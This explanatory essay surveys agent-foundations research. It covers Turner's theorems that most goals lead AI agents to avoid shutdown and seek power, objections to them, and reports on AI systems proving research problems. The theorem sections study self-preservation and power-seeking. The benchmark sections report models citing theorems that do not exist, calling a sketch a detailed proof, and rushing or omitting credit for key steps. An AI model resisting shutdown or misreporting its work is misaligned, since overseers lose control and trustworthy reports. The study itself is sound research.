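The first version of the power paper appeared in December 2019. Turner described the theory in a short talk the following June, published under his forum name, TurnTrout. A listener, habryka, objected that the result depended on a particular probability distribution over goals. Agents would shut themselves off, for example, if their goals were sampled only from those that favour being unable to act. Turner replied that his theorems assumed independent, identically distributed rewards, or the distribution that builds in the least information. This explained his choice of distribution but didn't show that the conclusion would hold under a different one.

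Turner told Filan that he tried to generalise his results every three months or so for about a year, and had the insight he needed on roughly the third attempt. He didn't say what the insight was, but it was probably the use of symmetry. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, an account by a colleague who studied the paper while Turner was rewriting it, treats symmetry as the key idea. Turner still relied on independent rewards in his June 2020 talk, which suggests that the insight came later.

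A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which states receive them. If the three lasting states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possibilities.

| Shutdown | Room 1 | Room 2 | Best action when γ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the hallway |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the hallway |
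| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the hallway |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the hallway |

Four of the six favour the hallway. This count doesn't involve probabilities, and it is the same for any three different rewards, including those chosen to make shutdown attractive.

The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutting down with one that favours entering the hallway, by swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and Room 1. No two functions get the same partner, so at least as many functions favour the hallway as favour shutdown. Strictly more favour the hallway, because the functions that give Room 2 the highest reward also favour it and belong to no pair.

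Turner and his co-authors apply the same reasoning whenever the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another. They use "most" in a weak sense, requiring only that, for every distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its permuted versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. A commenter on the colleague's account, evidently Turner, explained that the results about which action is optimal cover every distribution, but the results about POWER require bounded rewards so that the average exists.

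One theorem holds for any discount rate but requires one choice's options to contain an exact copy of the other's. Turner's example is someone who needs groceries and can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of their life. Insulting the friend leaves the same options except those that involve the friend's help. A second theorem covers more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the final states or the cycles of states they end up repeating matter. In Pac-Man, letting a ghost catch the player leads to one final screen, while surviving keeps thousands of other endings and cycles available. Most permutations of any reward function therefore favour survival, even if the function has nothing to do with the game's score.

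This answers part of habryka's complaint. The theorems now cover every distribution, including one under which the agent is certain to want to be shut down. That agent will still shut down, but most permutations of its reward function would lead it to stay on. The result still depends on a similar choice, though, because the count gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others.

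### Cases where the informal claim fails

Making the claim precise also revealed exceptions to it. Suppose someone has a device that can teleport them anywhere on Earth except one place, and they could spend an extra step upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade increases their power, but most people want to go to one of the other places and would do better to go there immediately. Whether an action tends to be optimal depends on how many goals it is best for, whereas POWER also depends on how much better the person could do at each goal. Some alignment researchers told Turner that such exceptions made them suspicious of his model, because they had thought the informal claim was true.

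Filan found a stranger exception, in which Pac-Man always ends with the same screen, however the player dies. Dying early would then no longer rule out other final screens. Turner agreed that agents maximising long-run average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive in this case. He also agreed that such agents would be a poor model of intelligent agents here, and suggested using agents that discount the future slightly instead.

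### Decision rules that are not optimal

Nobody expects a real AI system to follow an optimal policy in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and chooses between sets of outcomes. It is retargetable from set A to set B if changing the parameter can change its choice from A to B.

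One of their examples is a decision rule with no goal. It takes a whole number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A rule that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

According to the theorem, a retargetable rule leads to the larger set of outcomes for most parameter settings. Turner told Filan that the same tendency appears in agents that only usually pick the better option and in agents that settle for a good enough one. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that the follow-up work sets a lower bound on the strength of the tendency. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it. This goes beyond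 the earlier result, which required only that the functions favouring power be at least as numerous as the others.

The extension still does not connect these decision rules to trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training an agent with different rewards would give it different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, training is retargetable, and the theorem predicts that most reward settings will produce agents that seek power. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

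| Date | Who | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, 2012 | Omohundro, Bostrom | The claim that most goals give reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Problem choice |
| 2015 | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | A model of an agent that moves resources between regions | Definition, proof |
| By 2019 | Turner | Side effects as changes in what the agent can attain | Reframing |
| 2019 | Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli | A penalty for those changes | Construction |
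| 2019 | Turner | Asking why random goals work in the penalty | Problem choice |
| 2019 | Turner and co-authors | Power as average optimal value | Definition |
| By June 2020 | Turner and co-authors | Theorems for independent, identically distributed rewards | Proof |
| By 2021 | Turner | "Most goals" as a count of permutations | Reframing, definition |
| 2021 | Turner and co-authors | Theorems for every distribution | Proof |
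| By 2021 | Turner | Losing hope in limits on impact as a safeguard for powerful AI | Giving up an approach |
| 2022 | Turner and Tadepalli | Retargetable rules in place of optimal policies | Definition, proof |

Turner credits his progress to small examples and to a list of unsolved problems that he kept returning to. At one point he wondered whether instrumental convergence had a clean explanation or was just a collection of separate facts. He doesn't start by searching the literature, because he assumes that most questions in such a small field are still open.

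### Objections to the definitions

The main objections are to the definitions or to the conclusions people draw from the theorems, not to the proofs. In the 2020 talk, Turner objected to his own definition of power. If a dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone, some bizarre sequence of twitches might incapacitate every soldier who sees it. An optimal policy would begin with those twitches, so the person would have high POWER, although nobody would call them powerful. Turner preferred to ask how well a particular learning algorithm, such as one at human level, could achieve many goals from the same position.

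Filan raised a similar problem, using the example of an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. In the informal argument, this agent acquires computers. But an optimal policy writes down the correct digits without needing a computer, so assuming optimal behaviour removes one of the main reasons for wanting resources. Turner replied that the problem arises partly because the models don't represent an agent reasoning about its own thinking.

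Other objections target the definition of "most". Turner himself showed that instrumental convergence can disappear if goals may depend on the entire history of an agent's actions and observations. In the deterministic case, as many of these goals favour one action as another in every situation. Strong convergence returns if goals depend only on the observations. The theorems therefore rely on an assumption about what goals depend on, and counting permutations cannot test that assumption.

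Thorstad's Dreamland example exposes another such assumption. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner with two options. If sophisticated agents would see that the Dreamland states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown fails too. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by telling them about it.

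The first half of this dilemma, like the identical final screens in Pac-Man, shows that the conclusion depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The second half is weaker, because an agent trained to care about the outside world might regard all of Dreamland as a single worthless state, however many states its designers provided.

### From the theorems to catastrophe

More broadly, Thorstad aims to show that the theorems give little support to the argument that AI will disempower humanity. He groups his objections into five challenges.

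| Challenge | Objection to Turner's theorems | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Premise shifting | Agents that keep their options open need not take enough power to disempower humanity | The conclusion people draw |
| The wise fool problem | The model needs agents clever enough to take over, but too simple to weigh the reasons against it | The model of an agent |
| Designer neutrality | Counting permutations ignores the judgement of the people who design the system | The definition of "most" |
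| Threat durability | A simple change, such as Dreamland, might remove the threat | The choice of states |
| Amorality | The model leaves out moral understanding and motivation | The range of goals |

His example for amorality is someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would favour one of the other options over helping her, but this gives no reason to expect even a moderately moral person to harm her. The number of bad options matters only if the person's values resemble a random draw.

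Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how reliably people can give an AI system the goals they intend. The theorems describe what to expect from goals chosen without any information but don't measure how far real training departs from that.

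The premise-shifting objection is harder to answer. An agent that avoids shutdown has more POWER than one that doesn't, but it may have no reason to harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

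Turner conceded much of this before Thorstad wrote. He told Filan that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, because it assumes optimal policies and agents that can observe the whole state of the world. But in his 2022 thesis he estimated that, unless the field changes course, there is about a 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years, though he didn't set out the full case there.

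### Tarsney's reformulation of 2025

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reformulated the claim without some of Turner's assumptions. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events and care only about the final outcome, so the theory needs no discount rate or intermediate rewards. A random agent maximises expected utility for a utility function drawn at random. The distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function in advance, except that complete indifference has probability zero.

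His main step was a new definition. Turner measured power as an average, whereas Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He considers three ways in which one position can give more power than another:

- **Inclusion:** It offers every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose it.
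- **Interiority:** It extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction. A random agent then chooses it with probability 1.
- **Permuted inclusion:** It offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and at least one more. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

The last result is weaker because adding an option to a position may attract only agents that would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if they prefer outcome 2. The second lottery benefits only agents that would go down without it, so the probability of each choice remains one half.

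Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first two theorems are elementary, but argues that they still have practical consequences. An agent that can expand its options in every direction will risk a bad outcome to do so, if the risk is small enough. With some idealisation, the theorems also cover staying alive, gathering information and acquiring general-purpose resources.

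Tarsney then proves that in many situations, neither power nor any other instrumentally convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options without information about its final goals. Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. He argues that the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He leaves open whether it will be hard to train the tendency to seek power out of real systems.

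## What the discoveries have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six results. The unlocking step is the step that put the main result within reach. The time before that step is measured from an early published statement of the problem, so it is usually much longer than the time anyone spent working on the problem.

| Result | Unlocking step | Time before | Time after | Borrowed mathematics | People | Record |
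|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic truth | Reframing: accuracy about oneself as a fixed point (2012) | About 80 years after Tarski's theorem | Just over a week to a workable version | Kakutani's theorem, models of theories | 4 | One participant's account, without the failed versions |
| Löbian cooperation | Reframing: proofs about behaviour in place of matching code (2010) | 26 years after the first program that recognised its copies | Three years to PrudentBot | Löb's theorem, provability logic | 1, later 6 authors | Dated posts and drafts |
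| Reflective oracles | Reframing: self-reference as a game with mixed strategies (2014) | 21 years after the grain of truth condition | Five months to finished papers, over ten years to a corrected theorem | Kakutani's theorem, game theory | 3 | Dated posts, but the 2013 emails are private |
| Logical induction | Reframing and criterion: two goals as one condition on gamblers (2016) | 49 years after Hacking asked for a weaker standard, ten months after Garrabrant set the goal | A day for the core, six months for the paper | Brouwer's theorem, Dutch books | 2, later 5 authors | The discoverer's dated account, partly confirmed by posts |
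| Infra-Bayesianism | Definition: measures with an added constant (2020) | Three years after incomplete models | At most five months | Convex sets | 2 | Nothing on how the key step came about |
| Power-seeking theorems | Reframing: "most goals" as a count of permutations (by 2021) | About 12 years after Omohundro's claim | Unrecorded | Markov decision processes, symmetry | Turner and co-authors | A later interview and a dated talk |

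Anyone who picks out an unlocking step already knows what result it led to. In November 2015, Garrabrant's cleaner algorithm for the Benford test might have looked like the decisive step. All six results are also successes, and a feature they share might be just as common among failures. Testing whether the feature helped requires comparing them with at least one failure.

### Was the definition the hard part?

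Garrabrant spent about ten months looking for the right condition for logical induction, and the core proof then took a day. The speed surprised his colleagues. When MIRI (2016) answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, Soares recalled naming five large open problems there a year earlier and saying he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He now thought logical induction was serious progress on two of them, perhaps three. Asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the year, he suggested that it had spent too long writing up results, including logical induction.

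In earlier stages of the same project, by contrast, Garrabrant stated the Benford test and inductive coherence quickly, but it took months to find algorithms that met them.

The existence proofs for probabilistic truth and reflective oracles each took a single application of Kakutani's theorem once someone had defined a suitable map. Other proofs and constructions took longer. LaVictoire's group already knew what kind of agent it wanted but needed software to find PrudentBot, and nine years passed between the first claimed solution of the grain of truth problem and a correct proof.

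The power-seeking theorems are the hardest case to classify. Turner defined power in 2019, but he probably needed another definition, of "most goals", to extend his theorems, and the proof that uses it is short. This seems to support the claim, but critics still dispute both definitions, and a definition that makes a theorem easy to prove may not capture what people wanted to know.

Overall, the claim holds for existence proofs that apply a known theorem, but not for explicit constructions or for results that depend on many details being right.

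### The recurring tools

*Fixed Point Discussion*, a 2018 post for people learning the field's mathematics, sorts fixed-point theorems into three families:

- **Topological:** Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee that a suitable map has a fixed point without showing where it is.
- **Diagonal:** These theorems construct a fixed point by feeding a function its own code. The theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski rely on this trick, as does Turing's proof about halting.
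- **Iterative:** These theorems find a fixed point by applying a map repeatedly. For example, anyone who keeps pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians will end up near 0.739.

According to the post, probabilistic truth, reflective oracles and logical induction use topological fixed-point theorems, while Löbian cooperation uses diagonal ones. So four of the six results depend on fixed points, though in two quite different ways. Infra-Bayesianism depends mainly on convexity, and the power-seeking theorems on symmetry. The optimal values in Turner's definition of power are also fixed points, of the iterative kind, but that is a textbook result and his new arguments don't depend on it.

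The three topological cases are not independent evidence either, because a small group was reusing a tool that had already worked for them. Christiano brought the idea to the November 2012 workshop, Fallenstein built on his result, and Taylor had worked on reflective oracles before she suggested continuity for logical induction. The pattern also has a mathematical reason, since an agent that predicts itself is in much the same position as the players in Nash's proof, whose best choices depend on each other.

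According to the post, results that use topological theorems directly inherit most of the theorems' drawbacks, such as the lack of a principled way to choose among several fixed points. Slepnev's question about reflective oracles was an example of this.

### What failed attempts contributed

Several criteria came directly from the failures of earlier programs or algorithms. CliqueBot could not recognise a rewritten copy of itself, which led Slepnev to conditions for cooperation that survives rewriting. FairBot cooperated needlessly with CooperateBot, so LaVictoire required a better program to defect against CooperateBot. Garrabrant noticed that an algorithm that met one goal failed another, and decided to combine the two goals.

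The Benford test came out of a conversation about the late digits of π, not from the failure of Garrabrant's 2013 proposal. Nobody listed the versions of probabilistic truth that failed in November 2012, so we cannot tell what they contributed. When Turner looked for theorems that covered every distribution, he may have had an objection in mind rather than a failed attempt.

At the 2016 question session, Taylor said that a good researcher at MIRI could think about a difficult philosophical problem and break off parts of it to formalise. In the case of logical uncertainty, researchers had begun with a vague question about how to reason well under mathematical uncertainty. They turned some of their thoughts into formal requirements and algorithms, proved some things possible and others impossible, and eventually found a way to satisfy many of the requirements at once. She added that MIRI's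 questions usually had the form "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?", which lets researchers ignore at first how much computation a solution would need.

This agrees with Garrabrant's account, but Taylor co-wrote the paper and was speaking a month after its release. MIRI acknowledged in the same session that the intermediate results had not impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

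### Logical counterfactuals, a problem without an agreed criterion

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Decisions seem to require such claims. If a deterministic program will take five dollars, the statement "the program takes ten" is logically false, yet the program has to compute what taking ten would yield. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so assuming the false statement makes it possible to prove both that taking ten yields a fortune and that it yields nothing.

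In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argued that a theory of ideal decisions needs counterpossible reasoning, and discussed two ways to formalise it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they asked which laws of logic a program would break by giving an output other than its real one, and how this would affect other programs. They were unsure whether these questions were meaningful or whether a satisfactory method existed, but thought that a better theory of logical uncertainty might help. MIRI had such a theory a year later, but in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant were still asking whether there are any correct counterfactuals.

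The problem had received plenty of attention. Choosing the best available action was one of Soares's five open problems, and decision theory was the topic of MIRI's September 2013 workshop. Philosophers had discussed counterfactuals with impossible premises since at least the 1970s. Nobody has counted the hours spent on the problem, so the effort can be compared only roughly with what went into the six successes.

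The discoveries differ in whether researchers could check their answers independently. The Benford test had a known right answer, so Garrabrant could reject any algorithm that missed it. Researchers had no such check for counterfactuals. In the five-and-ten problem, it seems obvious from outside that the agent should take ten dollars rather than five. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone solving the problem from outside compares different agents to find one that takes the right action, while the agent itself has to compare its own possible actions. The agent could occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results, but Demski and Garrabrant see no guarantee that it would learn realistic counterfactuals without such experiments. The five-and-ten problem gives an example of bad reasoning to avoid but does not specify what good reasoning would be in general.

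Researchers also disagree about what kind of difficulty this is. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls it technical rather than philosophical. They argue that human brains show reasonable shortcuts exist, and that an agent only needs answers to narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek replies that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely applies to humans but may apply to artificial agents. *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* claims to give the single condition that every valid counterfactual meets, though its author wrote the first version in 47 minutes and calls the edited one a rough sketch.

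This failure fits the idea that an accepted criterion matters, but it does not show that the missing criterion prevented progress. If the question has no good answer, that would explain both the missing criterion and the lack of progress. A criterion also isn't enough by itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 what it would mean for an agent to tile, but every method the workshops found for proof-based agents still had some defect.

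### Could the results have come earlier?

Muehlhauser argued in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that theoretical discoveries often come much later than they could have. His examples included probabilistic truth and the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Good published the idea in 1959, and by Muehlhauser's count no professional philosopher analysed it until 2010. Muehlhauser guessed that progress is easiest where it brings no quick profit, where few good researchers have worked, where new tools have appeared, or where only people with unusual views value the answer. Decision theory puzzled him because many able people had already worked on it, yet participants at MIRI's September workshop still found easy results.

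One reader objected that Muehlhauser's examples looked easy because of hindsight, since all of them were problems that someone had already solved, and challenged him to name an easy discovery that nobody had yet made. Others thought that a path from one idea to the next looks short only after someone has searched through all the alternatives. In the same thread, a reader supported Muehlhauser with the example of Bell's theorem, which is about what quantum mechanics implies for distant particles. The theorem needs only first-year college mathematics, but it appeared some thirty years after the paper by Einstein and two colleagues that raised the question.

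Steinhardt replied from his own research experience that other people had already explored almost every promising idea he had. He usually made progress only when a problem required several tools that few people knew in combination. One of his papers needed three such tools, and someone else had already published similar work that used two of them but wasn't practical for large systems. He guessed that machine learning researchers find most of the easy applications of a new tool within about five years. He was also unimpressed by quick results on modal agents, because MIRI had invented that version of decision theory and nobody else studied it. Christiano agreed that progress on such a toy problem should be fast. More generally, he thought theory had so many plausibly important problems, and so few people to work on them, that progress was unsurprising.

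The table partly supports Muehlhauser. Kakutani's theorem dates from 1941 and Löb's from 1955, and people who took up these problems directly often made the key step within a few years. Much of the delay seems to have come before anyone chose the problem in its modern form. This fits his point about unusual views, since few people before 2010 wanted a theory of machines that reason about themselves. His argument is weaker for truth itself, because logicians had worked on Tarski's problem for decades but lacked a reason to accept probabilities in place of truth values. Steinhardt's five-year guess fits the period after that, since the three uses of topological fixed points came within about three and a half years.

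Some of the delay came from communication. MIRI tried to pay the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write up its decision theory for other philosophers, but the job turned out to be too much work. A reader suggested that such difficulties might help explain why theory advances slowly.

### What counts as progress

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, the nineteenth century, could have done it without first inventing transistors, if they had thought it urgent. Altair believes agent foundations is now in a similar position. He and his colleagues know plenty about agents and need to understand what they already know.

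He considers the field neither mathematics nor science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, while his subject is something real. Scientists test theories against observations, but the powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet, and he cannot think of an experiment that would help now. To him, progress means finding the right concepts, proving theorems about them and eventually using the theorems to build safer systems. After more than three years he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and he expected it might take several more.

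The most detailed reply to *Agent foundations* raised the problem of survivorship bias, arguing that people hear about the pure mathematics that later proved useful but not about the far larger amount that didn't. It added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal theory. Another reader answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and listed concepts that began with thinking rather than experiment, including information theory and Szilard's proposed answer to Maxwell's demon. The critic replied that scientists had refined such ideas by testing them.

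A different reader compared the field to string theory and asked for a prediction about real systems. Cole Wyeth, who had worked on the corrected grain of truth theorem, replied that he had predicted language models would approximate the ideal predictor behind Solomonoff induction fairly well without extra training. A test apparently supported this, though Wyeth called the evidence very loose.

In the successful cases, researchers could use criteria, much as they would use experiments, to find out that an idea was wrong. The Benford test, for example, ruled out six months of proposals. But testing ideas against a criterion doesn't establish that the criterion is the right one. The outside reviewers doubted that inductive coherence was the right criterion, and Thorstad has the same doubt about counting permutations.

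Altair's example also illustrates the value of a precise question. He wrote that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Readers objected that the theory was a tool for answering Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. If the readers are right, Turing began with a precise question that someone else had asked, while Altair is still looking for the right mathematical objects to study.

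## How well AI systems prove stated research problems

Most tests of AI on research mathematics start, as Turing may have, from a question that someone else has made precise. The definitions are also fixed, so the system only has to find the answer. Many of these tests require only a number or a formula, which a computer can check, but a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. First Proof, the test mentioned at the start, requires complete proofs, which mathematicians read.

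### Ten questions with encrypted answers

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) presented ten questions from the eleven authors' own research, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. The authors had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the answers encrypted and did not release the key until 13 February, so that AI systems could not look them up. Most of the questions were lemmas, small steps in larger works whose main results the authors thought were beyond current systems.

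They wrote that the test covers the final stage of research and that they "do not address the selection of questions to study, the formulation of new definitions," or the development of new theories.

The authors tried the questions on two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, with fixed prompts and no further help. The best answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct, but both had close precedents. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024. The answer to question 10 was more efficient than the human solution, but Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, then found its main idea in an earlier paper that the model hadn't cited.

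Several wrong answers solved an easier problem than the one posed. Question 3 required a random process with a particular long-run distribution and ruled out processes defined using that distribution. The models gave a standard method that works for any distribution because the process it produces is defined using that distribution. On question 1, ChatGPT relied on a brief sketch from the author's homepage and described it as a detailed proof.

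OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts at all ten questions by a model the company was still training. OpenAI first thought six of the attempts were probably correct. It withdrew its claim about question 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, leaving at least five that it still thought were probably correct.

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt, and they asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. For some questions they chose the best of a few attempts. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the rules did not allow people to contribute mathematical ideas, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". The organisers later said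 that they had neither enforced rules nor graded the solutions.

An informed person who suggests retrying a strategy adds no new mathematics, but tells the model which of its ideas they find promising. This experiment doesn't show how many questions the model would have answered alone. OpenAI also didn't report the cost.

### The second batch, with referees

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), the organisers, ran the next test themselves and reported it in *First Proof Second Batch*. They used ten more unpublished problems, with human proofs of up to eight pages. They had discarded one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a source that made it easy. Ordinary versions of the leading models failed on all ten problems.

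One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three experts read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how poor its writing or citations were.

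| System | Main model | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil missed problem 6 because of a technical failure. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved the problem, since its main model did. This is why *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven". Software faults also spoiled some of Momus's work, so its score is weak evidence of Gemini's ability. Moonshot received passing grades on the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at about 41 times the cost.

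Together, the systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. The time people had needed for a problem was a poor predictor of whether a system could solve it. Problem 6, on lattices built from trees, took two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, took the mathematician Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system solved it. In its attempt, ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, but that paper contains no such theorem.

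This was an extreme case of a common fault. Referees found that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain it. The systems did best when a similar proof already existed. Problem 2 was a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently solved after about four years of intermittent work. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two did not cite him.

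In problem 5, on a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil used a known lemma differently from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. In problem 7, all four systems found a counterexample even though the definition of the object was new.

Problem 3 asked for which probabilities an inequality always holds. The human authors' main idea was to connect it to a conjecture about sums of numbers, on which other mathematicians had already made progress. None of the systems made this connection. ProofCouncil passed without a complete answer because it proved the inequality for some other values, including a family that appeared to be new.

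### The third batch, October 2026

For the third batch, the organisers raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages. They also deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own, a harness from Anthropic, and a new version of ProofCouncil built mainly around Astra. Each system again had one attempt per problem and no human help.

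First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly for $1,888, and Astra alone answered seven for $36. Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system. A fifth system cost about $2,000 and made major errors on all ten problems. It was built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download and run.

The problems and scoring had changed since June, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But OpenAI's model solved two more problems for less than a third of the cost, even though proofs could be longer. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

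### Problems that nobody had solved

Every problem in First Proof has a proof of a few pages, because somebody has already written one. This gives a solver an advantage over someone working on an open problem, which may have no short proof or may be a false statement.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The model then translated each proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs fill 249 pages. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions had no gaps.

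OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests that this was the total, but Willison (2026) interpreted it in a blog post as the cost of each solution. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. A Lean check can't detect inadequate citation because it only verifies that a proof is valid.

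The following month OpenAI claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that a group of AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to check it in Lean. The computing reportedly cost millions of dollars. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, said the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof still needed review.

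### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The manuscripts are in 372 groups, and each group covers one problem or several related ones. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

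People chose the problems and decided which results to publish, but seem to have supplied little of the mathematics. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published about one group for every eleven problems it tried, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per published group was about eleven times higher.

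That ratio is not exactly a success rate, because the model may have solved other problems too. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment. Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

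About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. The only remaining possible error in these is that the Lean statement differs from the original problem, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the two matched. The other 58% depend on human readers to check them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 more. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the work but did not endorse the results.

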